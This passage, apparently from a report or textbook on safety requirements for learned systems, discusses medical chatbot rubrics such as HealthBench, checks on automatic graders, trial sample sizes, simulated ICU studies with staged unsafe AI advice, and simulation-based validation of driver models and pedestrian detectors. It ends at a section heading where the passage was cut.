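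The participants were all experienced developers, the task was low-stakes, and few had time for a second round. But later projects have run into the same problem. The ethnographic study *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) followed a chatbot team whose subject experts helped write grading criteria. When the experts then compared chatbot outputs with an automatic judge's scores, they disagreed with some of the scores. Later, the developers did some of the grading themselves, reasoning that they had learned how the experts would apply the criteria. This saves the experts' time, but if the experts' views keep changing, the developers will be applying outdated ones.

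*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) raises a similar concern about systems that generate research ideas. A developer may tune a system to one set of human ratings and measure an improvement that disappears when people's standards change. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) criticises tools that make users state all their criteria in advance. Its own tool, Attune, builds scoring rules from what outputs with the same score have in common and how they differ from the rest.

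For safety requirements, the two kinds of drift need different treatment. A formative trial is meant to let people add criteria when they see new kinds of failure. Relaxing "all" to "most" because the model often fails may be sensible for nouns in tweets, but it would be dangerous for a rule such as "the chatbot never tells a patient to stop insulin". A team could let people add or tighten criteria freely, but require a written reason, unrelated to the model's performance, before anyone loosens one. It would also have to regrade the earlier outputs after each change, then freeze the criteria and run the summative trial on outputs that nobody has read.

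### Rubrics written by doctors

Requirements for a chatbot are hard to write in advance because users can ask about anything. One approach is to collect many realistic conversations and have experts list what a good reply to each must and must not contain. This list is called a rubric, and each criterion in it is in effect a requirement for one situation.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the largest early example in medicine. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria, about ten per conversation. Some conversations are synthetic, and others come from people trying to make models fail. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion has points, positive for something the reply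 should do and negative for something it shouldn't, and that a grader marks it as met or not met.

A made-up conversation shows how such a rubric works. Someone who uses an insulin pump at home tells a chatbot that they have been vomiting since morning and that their blood sugar is 18 millimoles per litre, which is high.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to get urgent medical help | +10 |
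| Tells the user to check for ketones, a sign of a dangerous lack of insulin | +7 |
| Asks how long the vomiting has lasted and whether the user can keep fluids down | +5 |
| Uses plain language | +3 |
| Suggests stopping insulin | −9 |

The grader adds up the points and divides by 25, the highest possible total. A short reply that meets only the first two criteria, in clumsy language, scores 17 out of 25, or 68%. A friendly reply that meets all four positive criteria but also suggests stopping insulin scores 16, or 64%. The second reply could kill the user, yet the scores are nearly equal. As with the 30-point penalty for the sepsis model, enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh a dangerous choice. A rubric used as a safety requirement therefore needs some criteria that fail the whole reply.

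An average over thousands of conversations can also hide failures. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower. They remained unreliable in emergencies and when they needed to ask the user for more information. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a single average would still hide this kind of weakness.

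### Checking the rubric and the grader

Doctors can't grade every reply, so OpenAI used a language model, GPT-4.1, to apply the HealthBench criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that, in OpenAI's comparison, GPT-4.1's grades agreed with doctors' grades about as well as doctors agree with one another.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests an automatic grader more severely. The researchers took 1,000 HealthBench conversations with replies from two models, Gemma and LLaMA, and reversed the meaning of the criteria. If a reply meets "tells the user to call an ambulance", it can't also meet "does not tell the user to call an ambulance", so the grader should change its verdict every time. It changed its verdict in only 16.8% of the pairs for Gemma and 32.2% for LLaMA. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may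 have been faulty, although the researchers checked them by hand. The grader still seems to have relied heavily on its overall assessment of the reply. A team that uses an automatic grader could run the same test on its own criteria before trusting the scores.

The criteria can also be wrong. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench doesn't justify how it weights its criteria or link them to medical evidence. *GAPS* instead generates criteria automatically from clinical guidelines. This makes them easier to trace, but guidelines don't cover everything a doctor would want in a reply to, for example, a frightened parent.

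*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) has a language model draft three to six criteria for each clinical question, and some of the instructions it gives the model would also help people write criteria. Each criterion must have a yes or no answer and contain the actual value. For example, the model should require that a reply "correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL" rather than just mentions creatinine, a measure of kidney function. For safety-critical decisions, one criterion must check that the reply doesn't make a dangerous recommendation. If a conclusion is debatable, the criterion should test the reasoning.

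Doctors' corrections to such drafts seem to help. *ClinAlign* (2026) trained models on either automatically drafted rubrics for 7,034 medical questions or versions that physicians had revised. The model trained on the revised rubrics scored 51.0 on one HealthBench measure, against 46.9 for the model trained on the drafts, but it scored lower on one measure in another medical test, 81.7 against 85.3. The HealthBench gain shows that one group of doctors moved the model closer to what another group had asked for, but it doesn't show that patients would be safer.

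Experts have written similar rubrics for other professions, such as ProfBench and PRBench, which *ExecRubrics* (2026) mentions. It also cites older research on assessment, which found that raters interpret vague criteria differently or fall back on an overall impression. In medicine, *HealthBench Professional* covers tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, such as advice on a patient's care, documentation and medical research. At least three physicians write the criteria for each example and settle disagreements over three phases. This resembles a series of formative trials, since the criteria can change between phases.

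Even 5,000 conversations are only a sample of what people will ask. As with any learned system, using a good score on that sample to predict how well the system will answer other questions relies on the smoothness assumption.

### How many people does a trial need?

Suppose that a problem affects a share p of users, and that n users chosen at random try the prototype. Each has a chance of 1 − p of not having the problem. The chance that none of them has it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is:

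1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a problem affects one user in ten, the chance that at least one of 15 participants will run into it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. If it affects one user in 100, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%.

| Share of users affected | Chance of seeing it with 5 people | With 15 people | With 30 people | People needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10 | 83% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% | 9 |
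| 1 in 10 | 41% | 79% | 96% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 14% | 26% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3% | 2,995 |

Small formative trials are a good way to find common problems, especially if the team fixes what it finds and tries again with new people. They provide very little evidence about rare ones. If 15 nurses use a pump without any trouble, the share of all nurses who would have trouble could still be as high as 18%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance (0.82¹⁵) that none of the 15 would.

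Small summative trials have a similar weakness. Under the ten-second requirement, at least 14 of 15 nurses would have to read the screen correctly, because 13 of 15 is less than 90%. If only 80% of all nurses can read it, the screen has about a 17% chance of passing. If exactly 90% can, which meets the requirement, it has about a 45% chance of failing. A team that wants a reliable answer needs more nurses or a screen that is much better than the requirement.

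The formula also assumes that the participants are typical of all users, that they don't influence one another, and that the team recognises a problem when it happens. If the participants are volunteers who like new technology, the real chance of finding a problem could be much lower.

Automated tests allow much larger samples. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in one conversation in 1,000, a random set of 5,000 conversations has a 99% chance of including at least one. If the failure occurs in one conversation in 10,000, the chance falls to 39%, yet a service with a million conversations a day would still have about 100 such failures daily. HealthBench's conversations, however, were chosen for difficulty rather than at random. This should help expose failures, but the failure rate in the test can't be taken as the rate in ordinary use.

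A team can't recruit the thousands of hospital nurses it might need to observe a rare hazard by chance, but it can create the hazard on purpose. Suppose that a pump's sensor gives a false reading in one shift in 1,000, and that a third of nurses would fail to notice (both figures are invented). If 15 nurses each work one ordinary shift with the pump, the chance of seeing anyone miss a false reading is about 0.5%. If the team makes the sensor fail in every session, the chance rises to 99.8%. The trial then measures how people respond to the fault, but the team has to use engineering tests and records to find out how often the fault occurs. This method also works only for hazards that someone has already thought of. If nobody on the team knows that patients receive sugar in the fluid that carries their other drugs, no session will include it, however many nurses take part.

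## What does a staged simulation with real practitioners show that interviews do not?

A participant simulation shows what people do when a machine goes wrong, while an interview records what they expect to do. Because a mannequin can't be harmed, researchers can also stage faults that no hospital would allow with a real patient.

Developers rarely run staged simulations with practitioners before a system reaches patients. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a systematic review, found that only one of 20 studies used simulation to evaluate a system before live use. That study gave 14 doctors written cases rather than a staged ward.

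### Six patients and an invented AI

A fuller example comes from *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), by the Imperial College group behind the AI Clinician. In a simulated ward, 38 intensive-care doctors each treated six mannequin patients with sepsis, for a total of 228 trials. The doctors could examine the mannequin, read a handover note and a paper chart, and watch a monitor. A researcher played the nurse and gave only standard answers.

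The researchers also made up the AI's advice. They wrote safe recommendations for 152 trials and unsafe ones for 76. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses and underdoses, similar to those the group had defined for the AI Clinician. The researchers told the doctors that the system had performed well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it on current patients, and afterwards explained that there was no system.

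Each trial had four steps:

1. The doctor assessed the patient, chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, gave a confidence rating and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion.
2. A large screen showed the AI's doses, with four kinds of explanation.
3. The doctor said how far they agreed, then chose doses again and could again ask for a second opinion.
4. The doctor said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them.

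The last step separates advice a doctor merely disagrees with from advice they consider dangerous. Every doctor received safe advice for the first patient, to establish some trust, and unsafe advice for two of the other five.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe advice rises to 92% if it includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion, and the paper's abstract gives this higher figure as the share who rejected the advice. The higher figure is right only if the senior colleague would have spotted the danger, which the study didn't test. Even then, about six of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have got through.

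In one of each doctor's unsafe trials, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe dose to allowing it. With so few cases, the true share of doctors who would switch could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 18%. Still, interviews probably could not have produced even a rough figure, because few doctors would predict that a nurse could talk them into allowing a dangerous dose.

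Because the doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, nearly every stop would concern safe advice if unsafe recommendations were rare. If one recommendation in 100 were unsafe (an invented rate) and doctors behaved as they did in the study, then out of 1,000 recommendations they would stop about eight of the ten unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. Some of those 287 stops might be reasonable, since the doctors' own first prescriptions varied widely even with identical information. But a hospital that required a call to a senior doctor after every stop would have about 295 calls per 1,000 recommendations.

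### How far the advice moved the dose

Doctors changed their prescription in 46% of trials after seeing the advice. To measure how much, Festor and colleagues used this formula:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) ÷ (advised dose − initial dose)

A result of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Suppose a doctor first chooses a vasopressor dose of 0.10 micrograms per kg per minute, the AI recommends 0.15, and the doctor settles on 0.11. The influence is 0.01 ÷ 0.05, or 0.2. If the AI had recommended 0.50 and the doctor had settled on 0.18, the influence would be 0.08 ÷ 0.40, also 0.2. The doctor gives both recommendations the same weight, but the extreme one moves the dose eight times as far.

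Something similar seems to have happened in the study, where influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, yet the average vasopressor dose shifted by 0.08 after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. Fluid doses shifted less after unsafe advice (40 ml an hour) than after safe advice (80 ml an hour). A doctor can therefore refuse to let a machine give a dangerous dose and still prescribe a different dose than they would have without seeing its advice. The influence formula also gives no result when the advice equals the doctor's first choice, and it exaggerates small changes when the two are close.

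The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be the ones who asked for a second opinion. In one scenario, unsafe advice clearly shifted the vasopressor doses overall, but the effect was not apparent among doctors who had not asked for help.

### What doctors looked at

People interviewed about the insulin pump wanted feedback on what the AI was doing, and explanations are a common way to provide it. In theory, a doctor who sees a strange dose will read the explanation, find it unconvincing and reject the dose. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, tested part of this theory in the same experiment, using glasses that recorded where the doctors looked.

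The screen showed how much better the AI rated its chosen dose than the alternatives, the predicted effect on short-term mortality, the five patient measurements that mattered most, and the three most influential past cases. Afterwards the doctors rated the explanations as useful, at 3.2 out of 4 on average. But their ratings of each kind of explanation were unrelated to how often they had looked at it.

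Doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra looks were at the recommended dose. They looked at each explanation about 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that could easily be chance. They also didn't go back to the chart or the monitor more often to work out what was wrong. They seem to have recognised an extreme dose as soon as they saw it.

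The gaze data came from only 19 of the 38 doctors, because the equipment failed to track the others reliably. Senior doctors made up 32% of this group, compared with 55% of the full sample. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small to rule out a real increase in attention to the explanations. They also used the same explanations for the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so they could not test whether a better explanation would have exposed a bad dose. They suggest a larger experiment that combines safe and unsafe advice with good, poor or no explanations.

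Until someone runs that experiment, a developer has little reason to count explanations as a safeguard against unsafe doses. Requiring the system to explain each recommendation may have other benefits, such as helping staff learn how it works, but the doctors' high ratings are not evidence that explanations prevent harm.

### Requirements from the simulated ward

The Imperial results suggest several requirements, mostly about the hospital rather than the software. Festor and colleagues themselves propose that junior doctors might use some tools only if they can get senior advice. The wording and the time limit below are illustrative.

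| Finding | Draft requirement | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with under five years' intensive-care experience asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, against 28% for the others | A junior doctor uses the tool only when a senior doctor can respond within ten minutes | Would the senior doctor spot the error? |
| Some unsafe doses got through, and others shifted what doctors prescribed | The software withholds any dose outside preset limits, so that nobody sees it | What about the rare patient who needs such a dose? |
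| A nurse's arguments persuaded two junior doctors | Nurses and doctors receive a briefing on the tool's limits and on who is legally responsible | Does a briefing work? The study suggests one but didn't test it |
| Doctors stopped 29% of safe recommendations | The hospital records why doctors reject a dose and reviews the reasons every month | How often is the doctor right? |

The first requirement would be hardest to meet at night, when fewer senior doctors are in the building. A hospital that can't meet it then would have to restrict the tool to certain shifts. Senior doctors need some protection too. They rarely asked for help, and about 9% of the unsafe recommendations they received were neither stopped nor referred to anyone, compared with 6% for juniors. The difference was not significant, so experience alone doesn't appear to be a sufficient safeguard.

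### Why 83% is probably too high for a real ward

The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme. When the team tested the cases beforehand on other intensive-care doctors, those doctors agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. A real system might also make much less obvious errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Reading an image is a different task from choosing a dose, but the size of the fall is a reason not to apply the 83% to less obvious errors.

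The doctors also had no time limit and no other patients. The 19 with gaze data took an average of 5.4 minutes per case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, lists time pressure among the factors that can make clinicians accept wrong advice. One in three recommendations was unsafe, a rate no hospital would tolerate, and people may be less watchful when errors are rare. The procedure may also have helped the doctors catch unsafe advice, because each committed to a dose before seeing the AI's, and a researcher then asked directly whether they would stop it. On a ward, doctors might see the AI's advice first, and nobody might ask them that question.

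In the simulation, doctors made only one decision per patient. In practice, a doctor can try a dose, see how the blood pressure responds and correct it an hour later, which might limit the harm from bad advice. Doctors might also drift towards the AI's doses over a long shift. The study can't show which effect is stronger.

The participants volunteered, most likely through contacts or advertising at a single London hospital trust, and 21% had AI research experience. Intensive-care doctors usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and let the nurse adjust the dose. If hospitals keep working that way, a nurse might be the first to see a dangerous recommendation, but no real nurse took part.

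### A chatbot in a diabetic emergency

A simulation can also show how much a tool adds to the workload of a busy team. In *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm*, Monzani, Barra and colleagues (2026) asked 12 childhood diabetes specialists to each lead a team treating a simulated child with diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency in which a severe lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. Throughout the simulation, the teams could consult a chatbot that used GPT-4 with the latest treatment guidelines and a calculator.

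After the session, the specialists rated the chatbot in a questionnaire on a scale from −3 to +3, where scores below −0.8 count as negative. It scored +1.4 for novelty, −0.9 for attractiveness, −1.05 for clarity, −1.2 for efficiency and −1.1 for dependability. In structured debriefings, the specialists described entering precise, time-stamped measurements, picking out what mattered from long answers, and checking the results, all while treating the child.

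GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is long outdated. Complaints about long-winded answers, poor prioritising and difficulty with unusual cases are about the model, and newer models may do much better. Other findings are about the workflow and would apply to any chatbot used in the same way. Someone had to enter the data, and someone had to read and check the output at the busiest moment. The chatbot also received only what people entered, so it could not detect a change in the child's breathing.

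Those findings lead to requirements that don't depend on the model. The system could take blood results and their times directly from the hospital's equipment, and display the next step on one line, with details available on request. A team could test this by measuring how long staff spend using the system in the first half hour of a simulated emergency.

Monzani and colleagues conclude that the chatbot increased the specialists' mental workload, but no group treated the same case without it, so the study doesn't establish this. The paper also reports no treatment times or errors, so we can't tell whether the chatbot would have made the child's care better or worse. All 12 specialists belonged to the working group on Italy's guidelines for the condition, so they had less need than almost anyone for a chatbot that could recite them. A junior doctor alone at night might have rated it differently.

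### An assistant that listens to handoffs

A system that listens would save staff from typing. *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback* (Jalilian, Barra and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for training in handoffs, when the surgical team transfers a patient and the necessary information to intensive care. The system transcribes the conversation, fills in a 38-item checklist and lists the items nobody mentioned.

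The team interviewed four clinicians who teach handoffs, then held ten simulation sessions at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each session, two trainees acted out one handoff with a paper checklist and another with the assistant. The 20 trainees were medical students and first-year doctors, so the results provide little evidence about experienced staff.

This study allows a rough comparison between interview and simulation. One educator predicted that trainees who knew they were being recorded might avoid asking questions that could sound foolish. Trainees did change their behaviour in the simulation, but the change they described was speaking more carefully. One said, "We were more formal because we knew the AI was picking up everything." The sessions don't show whether recording also discouraged questions. A hospital should find out before it records real handoffs, because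 a question from the receiving team can reveal a missing allergy or a wrong dose.

The simulation also revealed problems with speech recognition. In an initial check, two educators read five scenarios aloud and found 18 errors in the five notes. Seven were wrong entries, five were omissions, three were in the wrong place, and three were additions. The assistant once wrote "ephedrine" when the speaker had said "phenylephrine", a different drug, and once changed "minimal" blood loss to "minimal (~50 mL)". The trainees' sessions produced more transcription errors than the educators' readings. One trainee with a foreign accent found that the system often got her medical terms wrong.

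The list of missed items would not catch the drug error. The software marks an item as missed only if its field is empty, so a field containing "ephedrine" counts as discussed. A safety requirement for clinical use might therefore be that the person handing over the patient confirms every drug name and dose before the note enters the record. Developers would also need to test the system in a noisy ward, with the accents of the staff who work there. The assistant used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have overtaken, so its error rate is a poor guide to current systems, but the empty-field rule would cause the same problem with any model.

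The trainees scored the assistant 74 out of 100 for usability, against 81 for paper, and reported a somewhat higher workload with the assistant, but neither difference was statistically significant. The study can't show whether the assistant reduces omissions, because the trainees stuck closely to written scripts and left little out with either method. To find out, researchers would need experienced staff to hand over a patient in their own words, with interruptions.

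### Practising in the real ward

Hospitals use in situ simulation, in which staff treat a mannequin in their own workplace, with their usual roles and equipment. One aim is to find latent safety threats, which are weaknesses that do no harm until something else goes wrong. An in situ simulation can show that a particular ward keeps its emergency trolley too far from the beds, which a simulation suite can't show because it has its own equipment and layout.

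*Resolving latent safety threats identified through in situ simulation* (Weller, Fahey-Williams and colleagues, 2025) studied a national training programme in New Zealand. Each half-day course included three emergencies based on real cases, followed by a discussion of what had made the work harder. The organisers did not try to provoke errors. Reports from 67 courses listed 885 threats, about 13 per course. None of the simulations was designed to test AI, but a new AI device would depend on the same rooms, equipment and procedures.

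The threats were easier to find than to remove. Weller and colleagues obtained follow-up reports after three months on 278 threats in 15 hospitals, and staff had resolved 28% of them.

| Type of threat | Number followed up | Resolved after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 46 | 48% |
| Environment, such as layout | 33 | 42% |
| Organisation | 19 | 32% |
| Tasks | 51 | 27% |
| Staff | 47 | 23% |
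| Teamwork | 77 | 12% |
| Other | 5 | 40% |

Staff dealt quickly with problems such as missing lead aprons, confusing oxygen connectors and a team leader whom nobody could identify. They made less progress when another department had to agree. For example, a national procedure for patients with heavy bleeding conflicted with how some hospitals ordered blood, and changing that involved the blood bank. Smaller hospitals resolved more threats, probably because staff could reach decision-makers.

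Threats that the researchers rated as extreme were hardly more likely to be resolved than those rated as moderate (32% versus 26%), and the difference could be due to chance. The hospitals never saw these ratings, which may partly explain why the difference was so small. The overall figure of 28% is also uncertain, because only 20 of the 67 courses supplied a follow-up report, local organisers judged for themselves whether a threat was resolved, and some changes take longer than three months. If the organisers who didn't reply had also done less about the threats, the true figure would be lower.

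A deadline may help get threats resolved. *Interprofessional Collaboration in Building In Situ Simulations to Identify Threats* describes a neonatal intensive care unit that held six simulations in the ten weeks before it moved to a new building. Staff and parents found 89 threats, including portable devices that didn't receive alarms, and 76% were resolved before the move. The two programmes are too different for a fair comparison, but opening a new unit gives managers a deadline, and often a budget, that an ordinary training day does not.

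A hospital could create a similar deadline for the insulin pump by requiring staff to rehearse a sensor failure and a lost network connection on the ward before the first patient uses the pump. The pump would stay out of use until staff had resolved every threat rated high or extreme. The hospital would then need to repeat the rehearsal to check that the changes work.

*Education alone is rarely enough* reports on an emergency department that held 30 simulations in three rounds over nine months. Repeating the simulations seems to have helped, as the typical risk score of the threats fell from 10.9 to 4.7. Problems with equipment and layout improved from one round to the next, but communication improved only after the department gave teams protected time to talk.

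### Twenty drivers and a UN regulation

In road safety, a simulator study supplied a number that regulators use. Under UN Regulation 157, systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways should avoid any crash that a "competent and careful" human driver could avoid. Testers therefore need a model of such a driver. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) explains the source of the figures that one of the regulation's two models uses when another car cuts in from the next lane.

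| Part of the model | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The driver starts to notice a cut-in | When the other car is more than 0.375 metres from its usual line | Observations of how much cars weave within their lanes |
| The driver judges it to be dangerous | 0.4 seconds | Driving simulator, 20 drivers |
| The driver starts to brake | 0.75 seconds | The figure that Japanese police and courts commonly use |
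| The brakes reach full force | 0.6 seconds | Emergency stops by drivers with safety training |
| Full braking | 7.6 metres per second, every second | Emergency stops by drivers with safety training |

Each of the 20 drivers experienced two cut-ins in the simulator. They took about 0.8 seconds to judge the first one dangerous and about 0.4 seconds for the second, when they knew what might happen. The association chose 0.4 seconds, reasoning that a careful driver is always alert to a possible cut-in.

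That choice makes the requirement stricter. Suppose a car cuts in 23 metres ahead, travelling 10 metres per second slower than the automated car. With the shorter time, the model driver closes 11.5 metres of the gap before braking and another 9.5 metres while slowing to the other car's speed, leaving 2 metres to spare, so the automated car must avoid the crash too. With 0.8 seconds, the model driver would close another 4 metres before braking and hit the other car, and testers would class the crash as unavoidable.

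The model can still set too low a standard. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested it on 38 real near-crashes from a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. They removed each driver's braking from the reconstructed event and let the model respond instead. It braked in 34 of the events, later than the real driver in 27 of them, and it crashed in three where the real driver had not.

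Those three crashes involved cars that moved sideways quickly. The model begins its 1.15-second delay only when the other car has drifted far enough, however fast it is moving. But 63% of the real drivers braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane. The 0.4 seconds may be an accurate measurement, but the model's delay starts too late. An automated car could therefore have the same three crashes and still match the benchmark.

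The comparison has its own bias, because Olleja and colleagues left out distracted drivers and the few events that ended in a crash. But two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and nobody had selected them for being competent or careful. The regulation's other model had the opposite problem, avoiding every crash but typically braking 0.7 seconds before the real drivers did, sometimes in response to slight movements within the next lane. Olleja and colleagues recommend that the models account for urgency, for instance by using the other car's sideways speed. A new simulator study could vary that speed and record when drivers begin to brake.

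## How can computer simulation show that the requirements themselves are wrong?

Olleja and colleagues found the fault in the UN benchmark by putting a simulated driver that followed the model exactly into reconstructed near-crashes. Developers can test the safety requirements for a learned component in much the same way. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, list two common ways to validate such requirements. Experts can review them, or developers can build a simulated system that obeys them, run it through operating scenarios and watch what happens. If the simulated car hits someone even though every part of it did what was required, the requirements have to change, because a better detector won't help.

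This test doesn't require training a detector, because the simulator provides every pedestrian's true position. A short program can adjust these positions by the errors that the requirements allow and pass the result to the car's braking software.

### A detector that meets its requirements exactly

Two example requirements from Hawkins and colleagues are that a detector shall identify pedestrians on or near a crossing when the car is 50 metres away, and that it shall identify the presence of any person with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Suppose a team takes the second to mean that the detector finds the person in 93% of the images that contain one. The other figures here are invented for illustration. A pedestrian is standing on the crossing. The detector processes ten images a second, full braking starts half a second after it first finds the pedestrian, and braking slows the car by 7 metres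 per second every second.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Images in a row, from 50 metres onwards, that the detector can miss without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 20.7 m | 21 |
| 80 km/h | 46.4 m | 1 |
| 100 km/h | 69.0 m | The car hits the pedestrian even if the detector misses nothing |

At 100 km/h the required range is too short. At 80 km/h the result depends on how the misses are spread. If each image has an independent 7% chance of a miss, the detector misses the pedestrian in the first two images in about one approach in 200 (0.07²). If it then finds the pedestrian in the third, the car hits them at about 12 km/h.

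The detector could also miss the same people every time. A detector that finds 93 pedestrians out of 100 in every image and never finds the other seven, perhaps because they use wheelchairs, still has an accuracy of 0.93. The car would hit those seven at any speed. A better requirement would be for the detector to find each pedestrian within 0.3 seconds of the car coming within 80 metres of them. The car could then stop in time at all three speeds, with 2.7 metres to spare at the highest. No learned detector will manage this for every pedestrian, so someone still has to decide how many exceptions are acceptable.

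Hawkins and colleagues describe the method in one sentence and don't discuss how poorly the simulated component should perform. The example suggests that it should perform as poorly as the requirements allow, because the problem wouldn't show up with typical errors.

Another of their example requirements limits the box that a detector draws around a pedestrian to at most 10% larger than the smallest box that would hold the whole person, but it sets no minimum size. Suppose a car estimates distance from the height of the box and brakes when a pedestrian seems to be 25 metres away. A box of half the correct height would make the person seem twice as far away, so at 50 km/h the car would react at 12.5 metres and hit the pedestrian at nearly 40 km/h. An expert reviewer might overlook the missing minimum, because people naturally assume that the box will fit.

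A collision in such a test rules out the detector as the cause, but the brakes or the planning software could still be at fault, so the team also has to check that those components meet their own requirements. Runs without a collision support the requirements only for the scenarios the team tried.

### From a failure back to a requirement

Bennaceur and colleagues start with a trained detector instead. Their framework, REAL, has six steps:

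1. The team arranges the stakeholders' goals in a tree. "Pedestrians can cross safely" is at the top. Below it are "always detect pedestrians" and "brake when there is one", each assigned to a component, and the assumption that the pedestrian is visible.
2. The team writes a grammar, a set of rules for what a scenario can contain. Each scenario combines an actor, an environment and a behaviour, such as a child, fog and crossing from the left.
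3. A program generates a batch of scenarios and runs them in a driving simulator. It gives higher scores to those that end in a collision, late braking or unnecessary braking, then combines and alters the high scorers to make the next batch.
4. The team separates valid failures from spurious ones. A failure is valid if the system breaks a requirement in a scenario that is physically plausible and within the stated operating conditions. A collision in extreme fog may be spurious, in which case it shows that nobody has stated a limit on fog.
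5. The team groups the valid failures and names the obstacle behind each group, meaning a condition that prevents a goal from being met. "The pedestrian appears too small in the image" is one.
6. The team changes the system, the requirement or the stated operating conditions, then runs the search again.

Bennaceur and colleagues tried this on a simple automated braking system in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The system detected objects with YOLOv5s, a small, fast model trained on a general set of photographs.

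| What varied | Simulation runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian type, clothing, direction and location | 25 | Detection of both adults and children was unreliable |
| Adult or child | Not stated | The system never detected children confidently enough to brake, and was fairly reliable with adults |
| Distance and crossing direction | 15 for each combination and pedestrian type | Failures at short distance, including one with an adult, possibly because of a cluttered background |
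| Brightness and contrast of clothing | 15 with adults, 15 with children | The car braked late for at least one adult in bright clothes, and detection of children stayed unreliable |
| 50% fog | 5 with adults, 5 with children | The system missed every child and sometimes detected adults late |

The team grouped these failures into three obstacles: small pedestrians, poor contrast with the background, and fog. It then tried five repairs.

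| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Use a larger version of the detector | Average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Train on 1,000 labelled examples of children | In scenarios that had failed before, collisions fell from 100% to none in normal weather, and successful stops in 50% fog rose from none to 100% |
| Train on 50 labelled failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures with children and fog remained |
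| Brake gently from 30% confidence and fully above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |
| Rewrite the requirements | The team added visibility limits, thresholds for processing time and confidence, and different braking guarantees for different levels of uncertainty |

Bennaceur and colleagues blame the larger detector's late braking on its processing time, which rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds. But even at 100 km/h, a car travels less than 5 centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds. The cause was probably something else, so a team that accepted this diagnosis could write a requirement that strictly limits processing time but prevents hardly any collisions.

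The success with 1,000 examples of children is also limited evidence. The examples came from a dataset made in CARLA, the simulator used for the tests, so the detector may have learned to recognize CARLA's children rather than real ones. If the fog result comes from five runs, as in the earlier fog experiment, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%.

Gentle braking at low confidence greatly reduced collisions without any retraining. It probably also caused more unnecessary braking, which was already a problem with the original system, but the paper doesn't report how often this happened with the new rule.

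The experiments give less evidence about the requirements themselves. "Always detect pedestrians" was a reasonable goal that the detector failed to meet. But the search showed that nobody had specified how small a pedestrian or how thick a fog the system must handle. The team then added such limits, but reports no test of whether the new requirements were better.

A team could combine the two methods to find out whether the detector or its requirements are at fault, by replaying each failed scenario with a simulated detector that only just meets the requirements. If the car no longer hits the pedestrian, the trained detector needs improvement. If it still does, the fault is in the requirements or another part of the car.

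No outside stakeholders took part in the study. Bennaceur and colleagues chose the goals, decided which failures were valid and selected the repairs themselves. They also varied only a few features of the scenarios. Their published code can handle pets and running pedestrians, but they would have to extend the grammar to test, for example, a pedestrian who falls over or gets in the way of a cyclist.

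### Virtual patients in place of animals

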